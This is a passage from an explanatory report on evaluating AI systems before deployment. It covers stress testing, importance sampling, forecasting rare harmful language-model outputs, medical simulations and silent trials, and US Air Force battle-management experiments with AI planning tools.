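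Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the older miles. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so crash statistics would have missed them even if freeways had been included. An organization running a rehearsal should therefore count dangerous actions as well as simulated deaths, because such actions are more frequent and an operator or luck may have prevented the harm.

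### Severe scenarios and injected faults

Ordinary cases produce few failures, so testers often try to provoke them. They can rebuild the worst recorded situations in a simulator and see what the system does. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

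These figures are encouraging, and they took no live miles to obtain. But a collection of human crashes mainly tests for human weaknesses. Waymo lists speeding, impairment and distraction among the leading causes of fatal crashes. Software does not drink or look at a phone, but it may misread a row of traffic cones that most people would understand, and records of human crashes would rarely include such a mistake. The percentages also apply only to these crashes, so nobody can convert them into a failure rate for live driving without knowing how often each kind of situation arises.

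Fault injection applies the same idea to equipment and data. Testers list the ways a component could fail, cause one of those failures while the system is running, and record whether the system detects it and falls back to something safe. With a dosing adviser, they might freeze the blood pressure reading or attach another patient's weight to the record. Unlike a seeded error, which replaces the system's output, an injected fault changes its input, so the system itself produces any bad advice that follows.

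This can save many trials. Suppose the blood pressure reading freezes in 1 case out of 1,000, and testers freeze it 300 times without getting unsafe advice. By the rule of three, unsafe advice follows at most about 1% of frozen readings, so this fault leads to unsafe advice in at most about 1 case in 100,000. An ordinary rehearsal would need 300,000 cases without unsafe advice to support the same claim. But the calculation relies on maintenance records for the 1 in 1,000 figure, and it covers only the faults on the list. Real faults may also occur together, as when a power dip freezes several readings at once.

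### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately uses a larger share of dangerous cases than live work contains, then corrects for the difference. Testers first estimate how common each kind of case is in live work. For the rehearsal, they include more of the kinds they expect to cause trouble, and they weight each case by its kind's live share divided by its rehearsal share. The estimated live failure rate is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the total number of rehearsed cases.

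Suppose hard cases make up 1% of live work, and the system fails in 1% of them but never in easy ones. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary rehearsal of 2,000 cases would include about 20 hard ones and would probably show no failure. If testers instead make half of the 2,000 cases hard, they can expect about ten failures. To correct for the extra hard cases, they weight each one by its share of live work divided by its share of the rehearsal, which is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. With ten failures, the estimated overall rate is 10 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

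The estimate depends on knowing what share of live work each kind of case makes up. If hard cases are really 3% of live work, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

The weighted estimate also depends on the testers being right about which cases are easy. In the example, 1,000 easy cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% among easy cases. That would mean about 30 failures in 10,000 live decisions, far more than the weighted estimate of one. Testers can therefore rely on the low estimate only if they have other evidence that the easy cases are safe, such as results from a large offline benchmark.

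### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program searches a simulator for the most likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration created ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the steps. Testers first define the failure, in this case a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator contains models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. The learning program controls these only indirectly, by choosing the seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its random events. At each moment the program's score depends on the logarithm of the probability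 of what just happened, so less probable events lower the score more. A run that ends without a near collision receives an infinite penalty.

Adding the logarithms for every moment gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The program therefore learns to reach a near collision by the most probable route it can find. A slightly late response from a pilot lowers the total only a little, while two sensors failing together lowers it a lot. Engineers can then inspect the sequence and decide whether to change the system.

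The search took place while ACAS X was still in development, when changes were easier to make. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted the system as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Because the search steered towards failures, it did not by itself measure how often they occur. The evidence that ACAS X made large improvements over TCAS in safety and in the number of alerts came from running both systems on sets of aircraft encounters.

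*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) discusses two problems with searching for failures in language models. A search may find failures too rare to matter, and it may miss common ones because it covered the wrong area or stopped too early. The scoring in adaptive stress testing reduces the first problem, as long as the simulator's probabilities are about right. The second remains, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the same search can find known faults.

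### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues propose forecasting rare failures from the ones testers can measure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question harmlessly one time and harmfully the next. If testers ask the same question 500 times and get five harmful answers, its elicitation probability is 1%. Even a question that seems harmless may have a small elicitation probability, and the largest of these probabilities grows in a fairly regular way as testers try more questions.

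The testers measure the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 questions. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. They then plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests the points will often lie close to a straight line. The testers extend the line to the number of questions they expect in live use, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

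For example, suppose the worst question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, or 10^−3, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 100 attempts, or 10^−2. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 1.33, or a probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of 0.89, or about 13%. A model that looked fairly safe on 1,000 questions would therefore face at least one question in live use that often produced a harmful answer.

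Jones, Tong and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their worst-question forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

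Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something nobody has yet seen, but the organization could still get ten failures when it planned for one. The line is based on only ten points, so a different set of questions can move it a lot. The experiments also varied only the number of questions, not the kind. Real users may ask new kinds of question, and attackers change theirs after seeing what fails.

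*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses extreme value theory to estimate the chance that at least one of n future questions will exceed a chosen level of risk. Its formula has the same form as the one for clean exercises, except that p is the share of questions above that level.

An organization could apply this method after an exercise by giving the AI each recorded case several hundred times. This would work only if the AI's answers to the same case vary, since a system that always gives the same answer has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1. It also wouldn't work for the operators, because a doctor can't judge the same patient afresh 500 times. The forecast would therefore cover only the AI's failures, and the organization would still have to find out how many the operators would catch.

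### When the simulator is wrong

Most of these methods rely on a simulator or on somebody's estimate of live conditions, and extra runs cannot correct an error in either. Suppose engineers simulate 100 million aircraft encounters and see 10,000 near collisions. The simulated rate is 1 in 10,000, with a statistical uncertainty of about 2% either way. But if the simulated pilots all respond to an alert within five seconds, while some real pilots take ten, the real rate could be 1 in 2,000. Another billion runs would still give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000.

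To find such errors, engineers compare the simulator with field data, usually beginning with its parts. They can check simulated sensor noise against recordings from real sensors, and simulated reaction times against those of real pilots. The whole distribution has to match, because a simulator can get the average right and still omit the few slow responses that lead to collisions.

Engineers can replay real episodes by giving the simulated system the recorded inputs and comparing the results with the record. Replay is most convincing while the system behaves as it did in reality. Once it turns left where the real aircraft turned right, the recording no longer shows how everyone else would have responded, so the simulator has to model their reactions.

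A harder check is to predict something before measuring it. If the simulator predicts 40 alerts per 1,000 flights and the next 10,000 flights produce 600 instead of 400, some part of the simulator is wrong. Engineers should use new data for this, because a simulator adjusted to match last year's flights will match them even if it is wrong about other things. A silent trial is a good source because it supplies live cases without letting the system affect them. Simulated people have to be compared with real people. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated chatbot users failed this check because their results correlated only weakly with those of human users.

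Field data cover many ordinary events but few of the dangerous ones the simulator is supposed to explore, so a simulator may predict alerts accurately and still be wrong about collisions. Engineers can partly close this gap by checking its predictions of events in between, such as near misses. They can also repeat the simulation across the range of values consistent with the field data. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with quick pilots and 1 in 2,000 with slow ones, and the data are consistent with both, an organization that uses the result in a gate should assume 1 in 2,000.

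Engineers can also use every known live failure to test the simulator itself. They can rebuild the episode in the simulator and run the unrepaired software through it. Waymo's 13 or more entries into construction zones would be suitable cases. If the old software drove into the closure on the road but stops short of it in the simulator, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure. In that case, a repaired version stopping short in the simulator is not yet evidence that the repair works.

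## What have medical simulations and silent trials revealed?

Medical researchers have tried AI systems in simulators and silently alongside live care, although simulation is still uncommon. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to February 2025. Of the 20 studies that evaluated a system for emergency departments, eight tested it live or on incoming patients, seven used only past records, and one used simulation.

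### How often doctors stopped unsafe doses

The intensive care simulation at Imperial College London is among the most realistic of these rehearsals. The AI's recommendation was unsafe in 76 of the 228 trials. Festor and colleagues report that the 38 doctors would have stopped 83% of these unsafe doses, or about 63. The doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion on about seven more, which brings the total to 92%. In the other six trials, they neither stopped the unsafe dose nor asked for a senior opinion.

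The study's abstract gives only the 92% and compares it with 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% doesn't include requests for help, as the 92% does. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%, since both figures leave out those requests. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so counting requests would raise the 29% to at least 36%.

Asking for help is also a weaker safeguard than refusing the AI's recommendation. The doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any AI advice, so some of their later requests probably had nothing to do with the AI's error. Asking was easy in the simulator, but on a night shift the senior doctor may be asleep or busy with another patient. This matters most for junior doctors, who asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations,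 and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they can reach a senior.

Doctors who reject an AI's recommended dose may still prescribe one closer to it than they had first intended. After seeing the AI's advice, doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of trials. How far they moved towards the AI's dose (their "weight of advice") did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice.

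The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the nurse might be someone the doctor has trusted for years. Festor and colleagues suspect that a short briefing on the technology's limits would have prevented both switches, but they did not test this.

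### What the doctors looked at

Nineteen of the doctors also provided usable data from eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they evidently noticed something was odd.

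Doctors gave almost all their extra attention to the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations, including the predicted effect on mortality and the patient data that had influenced the AI most. Doctors looked at these only slightly more when the advice was unsafe, and the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. They also didn't look back significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. They may just have compared the AI's dose with the one they had already chosen. That is enough to catch an extreme dose, but a doctor might have to return to the chart to catch a moderately wrong one.

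The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. But for each type of explanation, their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A hospital that relied on the ratings could easily conclude that the explanations were protecting patients.

### Why 83% may be too high

One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and already high blood pressure. Specialists outside the experiment had checked that most clinicians would consider the unsafe doses inappropriate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses could overstate doctors' ability to stop errors.

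The lack of time pressure and competing demands probably helped too, as did the briefing. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients, which is a good reason to be suspicious. After every recommendation, they also asked whether the doctor would stop it, a question doctors on a real ward would have to think of themselves.

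Doctors can do much worse when errors in the advice are harder to recognize. Sánchez summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The Imperial researchers also invented the advice and began with a safe recommendation, so neither feature explains why their doctors did so much better. The more likely reason is that an extreme dose is easier to notice than a wrong mammogram category, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

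In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied real errors made by a language model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw answers from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

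On 48 occasions, CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. The physicians kept their correct answer 31 times (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. They also accepted correct advice more often when a source seemed to support it, 77% of the time compared with 34%. With apparent support, they therefore accepted correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, 77% of the time compared with 65%.

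The 35% is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the questions on which a source appeared to support a wrong answer may have been the hardest ones, where physicians would have wavered anyway. Telling physicians to ignore citations would remove useful evidence, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 66% when they did not. A rehearsal should instead include wrong answers with convincing sources.

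Experts overseeing a model sometimes catch its real errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model, and cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them. But the cardiologists often described these errors as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. By contrast, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in live use at 16 Kenyan clinics, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations that reviewers found also appeared in the final record.

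### A chatbot in an emergency

Doctors in the Imperial simulation received ready-made recommendations, but in an emergency, someone may have to give the AI information while also treating the patient. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, tested this with 12 specialists in childhood diabetes. Each led a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up dangerously in the blood. The teams had access throughout to a chatbot based on GPT-4, with current guidelines and a calculator added.

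Afterwards the specialists rated the chatbot on a scale from −3 to +3, where a score below −0.8 counts as negative. It scored +1.4 for novelty, but −0.9 for attractiveness, −1.05 for clarity, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but its advice was long and poorly tailored to the child's circumstances, so the specialists had to filter and check it when they had the least attention to spare. Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot added to the specialists' mental load.

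That conclusion comes from observation and interviews after the session. No control group treated the same emergency without the chatbot, and the article gives no figures on how well the teams treated the child. The specialists were also hard to impress. All of them had been active in the working group on Italy's guidelines for this emergency, so they were unlikely to learn much from advice based on guidelines. A junior doctor alone in a small hospital might have found the same chatbot more useful, or might have followed it more readily when it was wrong.

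GPT-4 is an old model, and its long answers and clumsiness with unusual cases are poor evidence about current systems. Other difficulties may remain with better models. A better model still won't have a parent's account of the child's normal behavior unless someone provides it. If a potassium result looks strange, someone may have to check whether the blood sample was damaged. Checking even good advice also takes attention. Typing is easier to eliminate, by connecting the AI to the monitors or a microphone.

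### A later simulation with a listening assistant

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, and had the assistant's help in 140 of them, chosen at random. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which are newer than Monzani's model but also out of date.

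Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They rated their satisfaction with the assistant 4.46 out of 5, although the average consultation lengthened from 329 to 364 seconds. The better reception fits the idea that typing was part of the problem in the diabetes simulation. But these doctors were less specialized, and their patients were not deteriorating during the consultation.

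The experiment also allowed an unusually good check for over-reliance, because the assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, including the 120 in which the doctor could not see them. When a wrong suggestion was visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases, or 57%. When a wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 cases, or 40%, because difficult cases mislead doctors and AI in similar ways. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred even if the doctor had not seen the suggestion. After adjustment, the match rate was 17 percentage points higher when the wrong suggestion was visible, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. The experiment was too small to tell whether showing the suggestions caused over-reliance.

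The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases, with a gain of 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter and a loss of about 8 in the easiest. However, the researchers ranked difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant had failed. If those doctors were just unlucky with a case, it would look hard and the assistant would look helpful. The doctors without the assistant also could not look anything up, as doctors can in practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, although the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

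Some researchers simulate the clinician as well as the patient. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) expanded 276 recorded interviews into 480,000 simulated decisions about depression and trauma. A program plays the psychologist and accepts, changes or defers the AI's diagnosis according to probabilities that the researchers chose. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%, but this result follows from those rules, so a hospital can learn little from it about what psychologists would do. The system is more useful for finding software faults, such as a button that stops working, before clinicians try it.

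### The kidney model and the image files

All these simulations used cases that researchers had selected or written. A silent trial uses cases as they arrive, which can make a large difference to a model's performance. The AUC of the infant kidney model described in *The silent trial* fell from 0.90 on past images to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than chance.

One model was meant to predict from a kidney ultrasound which infants would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions while the clinic treated patients as usual. The team had set the model's cutoff to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys. On the new images, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that were not obstructed.

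The researchers first corrected for two of the three shifts they had noticed, the patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were all JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and adjusting the new images in the same way as the originals did not help. Saving them as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUC to 0.85, or 0.84 without the age and side corrections. The file format therefore explained nearly all of the failure, although the changes in the patients were real and would have seemed a more natural explanation to a doctor.

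The team retrained the model on the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidney images. The AUC was 0.91, slightly above the original test's. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, and a clinic has to choose a cutoff. At the chosen cutoff, the model wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys in the original test, 68% in the first silent trial after the format was fixed, and 46% in the second, so the clinic would still have faced more false alarms than the original test suggested.

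A rehearsal using images prepared in the usual way would probably not have revealed this failure. In live use, clinicians would soon have become suspicious of a model that flagged every child, but they might not have noticed a fault that affected images from only one of several scanners.

The team also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients. In the second trial it caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six such images. By the same reasoning as for an exercise without failures, a model that misses up to 39% of such cases could still catch all six. A silent trial can therefore be large enough to measure overall performance but far too small to measure it for the patients the developers know least about.

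### When the right answer arrives

Silent trials also keep a model's predictions from influencing the outcome used to judge it. The kidney researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, a high score might have encouraged them to operate, and the operation would then have counted as a success for the model.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The team stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians, then compared them with the actual stays. Researchers can check a predicted stay as soon as the patient goes home, but they may have to wait much longer to confirm a possible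 cancer.

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used assumptions to avoid that wait. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a chest X-ray AI silently on 13,802 images referred by family doctors in June and July 2024. The AI could detect 124 kinds of finding, and the trusts had to decide which should move an X-ray to the front of the queue for a radiologist. For comparison, the researchers ran the AI on 1,282 older X-rays from patients known to have lung cancer.

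| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Known cancers given priority | Referred X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen after clinical review | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 classed as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The collection of known cancers could show only the benefit of a longer list of urgent findings. The silent trial showed that expanding the list from 18 findings to 32 would double the number of X-rays marked urgent. If too many are marked urgent, the label stops helping anyone. The trusts could consider this trade-off before it affected any patient's place in the queue.

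The trial provides much weaker evidence about missed cancers. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the referred patients had a detectable cancer rather than following them up to find out. They report that 99.95% of patients without a priority finding would be free of detectable lung cancer, but at a 1% cancer rate the figure would be 99% even if the AI chose patients at random. The known cancers also came only from X-rays on which a radiologist had already reported an abnormality, so the 95.9% figure does not cover cancers that radiologists overlooked. The trusts could later link the silent results to the cancer registry, as the researchers did with the older X-rays. The paper lists the suppliers of the AI and of the platform it ran on as affiliations.

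Waiting for patients' outcomes may not help at all in judging an AI that recommends treatment. If the AI silently recommends one antibiotic and the doctor prescribes another, nobody finds out how the patient would have done on the AI's choice. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared the AI's and the doctors' choices with prescribing rules for 493 admissions. The AI's choices agreed with the rules more often, but the study could not show that patients would have done better on them. A silent trial of an AI that advises on sepsis dosing would have the same problem.

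### What silent trials tend to leave out

The antibiotic study, described as a "retrospective shadow-mode" evaluation, used past records. Such a study can compare decisions, but it would not have caught the kidney model's problem with incoming files. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found wide variation in what researchers call these trials, why they run them and what they report. The review, published in *Nature Health*, covered 75 trials selected from 891 articles. Researchers running the trials paid little attention to how clinicians would use the system, and they reported technical measures such as AUC far more often than they checked the AI's outputs against what was established about the patients on site.

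Measures such as AUC also usually cover only the cases for which the AI produced an answer. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology, which three institutions have used to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from tissue slides. The software records each case because a trial can fail at many points. The system may miss an eligible patient, the slide may be unavailable, the computation may crash, or the result may arrive too late to matter. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, the system returns a result in time for 850, and 95% of those results are right. The measured accuracy is 95%, but only about 81% of eligible patients would have received a correct and timely answer.

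Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The kidney model is a good argument for this, because a difference in file formats can occur in any hospital and a test elsewhere would not reveal it. But if hospitals could meet the requirement by reporting an AUC, they would have little reason to count missing results or follow patients up, and they would still have no evidence about their clinicians.

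### Using silent trials and simulations together

Simulations show how clinicians react to AI errors that someone has chosen in advance. Hospitals can take those errors from a silent trial, which shows the ones the AI actually makes.

The proportion of AI errors that doctors catch in a simulation can depend heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose a diagnostic assistant gives 50 wrong answers in a silent trial of 1,000 patients. Five are absurd and 45 are plausible. In a simulation with the same mix, doctors catch 83% of the absurd errors, as the Imperial doctors did with extreme doses, and 35% of the plausible ones, as Chanda's physicians did when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. They would catch about 4 of the 5 absurd errors and 16 of the 45 plausible ones, or 40% overall. If the simulation contained only absurd errors, they would catch 83%.

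These rates come from different tasks, so a hospital would need to measure its own. It should also have some doctors handle the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, as Cusacovich and colleagues did. If 10 of the 30 errors that got through also appear when doctors work alone, the AI is responsible for at most 20 of them. The hospital can reduce those 20 by changing the display or the training, but the other 10 come from cases that are hard for everyone.

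## What have military exercises revealed?

A military exercise usually has an opposing force that plays the enemy, which can make it a harder test of an AI system and its users than the hospital simulations, where the patients did not work against their doctors. The organizers write a scenario that sets the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side. Controllers, who belong to neither side, decide who hit whom and introduce events that nobody can stage. Afterwards, the participants go through what happened in an after-action review.

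How much an exercise reveals depends largely on which of these parts the organizers script. In Millennium Challenge 2002, they scripted the ending. In Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a US Army experiment in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, the enemy was a trained regiment that could act freely. A British brigadier quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* said this freedom made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. Controllers can also announce an event instead of simulating it, a practice called white carding. In one series of Air Force experiments, they announced airfield closures this way because the simulation could not fully model the weather. Announcing a closure tests how planners respond to it, but not whether their software reads weather data correctly.

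*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) lists "exercise-driven experimentation" as one of four ways AI reaches armed forces. Developers and operators try a tool during training the force has already approved. In Exercise Talisman Sabre 2025, for example, allied forces used ConductorOS, a decision aid that combines data from many sensors. Kreps thinks this produces rapid learning, but warns that the results may overstate readiness if the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy.

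### Fast plans in the Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the most direct comparisons between people and AI. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The programmers write AI tools for one part of the job, and the battle managers work through simulated missions with and without the tools. The table gives the main published figures from two of these events. A plan is "valid" if the evaluators considered it workable and tactically sound.

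| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan operations across air, sea, space and cyberspace |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; about 70% valid for one company's tool | Less than a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans valid |

The DASH-2 times come from a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which calculates that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. The AI produced its first full set of plans 120 times faster. Yet Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, puts the speedup at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. These figures probably measure different parts of the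 process.

A commander needs to know how long it takes to produce a checked plan. The general said that people would still have to make sure the AI's plans were viable. If checking takes one minute per plan, all ten AI plans are ready after about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the three human plans, so most of the AI's speed advantage is gone. The battle manager could check only the plan that the software ranks highest, but then the ranking has to be good. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than anyone can review.

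The errors in DASH-2 were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and are probably harder to catch than the extreme doses in the Imperial College simulation. Ohlund said that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Finding such a fault is a good result for a two-week experiment, but the higher figure is a projection from the original run, not a measured score for the corrected algorithm.

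The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as humans in DASH-2. This is reassuring only if the humans did well. In DASH-3, which set a different task, fewer than half of the human plans were valid.

### Why 97% may be too high

The 97% and 48% figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's article for the Air Force's own publicity. They compare the best tool with people in general. Seven teams built tools, and the best of seven scores is usually better than the same tool would get in a second test. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages.

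Ohlund explained several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare, which was part of the task. Participants often forgot or misremembered what was in the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents they had received beforehand. They also had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data, because clearing new software for the real ones could have taken months.

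The comparison still has some value, because a real war would also present unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that retains all 20 pages has an advantage. But the company behind the best tool had first prepared those pages by standardizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The 97% therefore reflects both the tool and its engineers' preparation. In combat, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the briefing changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

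In DASH-2, a tool had trouble matching sensors to the weather, but in DASH-3 the controllers announced the weather's effects themselves. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether programmers had learned to avoid the earlier error. An organization that finds a fault in one exercise should make sure the same fault could show up in the next one.

A plan can also be valid but bad. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that ordinary reliability tests suit AI that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer, but are much less informative about AI that predicts an enemy's intentions or recommends a plan. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data. Evaluators can confirm that the aircraft have enough fuel and carry the right weapons, but this doesn't show whether the plan would beat an opponent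 who reacts to it.

Playing the plan against an opposing force that is free to choose its own moves is a better test, but a large exercise usually provides only one result. An AI opponent could play against the same plan a hundred times. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps contest, scheduled to begin on December 1, in which people face an AI adversary that adapts to their moves. The Marines intend it as a step towards using AI in wargames, but it will not test a planning aid. A similar opponent could test one, although the results would depend on whether it fought like the real enemy.

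### Three tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three kinds of AI tool in one experiment. The first identified objects in the incoming data, the second matched forces to those objects, and the third produced plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that software from different companies exchanged data successfully.

Linking tools can also compound their errors. If three linked tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and any mistake spoils the final plan, only about 73% of plans will be sound. More will be sound if a later tool or a battle manager corrects earlier mistakes. Testing each tool separately would not show whether mistakes are corrected or carried into the final plan.

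The published evidence from this experiment is mostly about speed. Ohlund said that analysis was continuing but that "initial trends" resembled earlier successes. A captain estimated that his team could complete five or six tasks with the AI in the time it had needed for one "a week ago", but the team had also gained a week of practice by then. The experimenters could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice by having half the crews work with the AI first and the other half work without it first.

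Changing the software during an exercise also makes the results harder to interpret. In DASH-2, the programmers often sat next to the battle managers and rewrote their tools after each 45-minute simulation. This is a good way to improve a tool, but the final scores may partly reflect how well the programmers had learned that scenario. A fair final test would freeze the software and use a scenario that its programmers had never seen.

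In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a release about a later experiment, Henley describes software that measured runs as they happened, both with and without the companies' tools. The release gives no figures for the validity of the plans or the battle managers' trust.

### What the exercises showed about people

Henley writes that operators' trust in AI steadily increased during DASH-3, but the evidence is a few quotations. One lieutenant, who began as a skeptic, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust in it as a starting point. Her view sounds sensible, but her comment does not show whether she could recognize the missing 20%.

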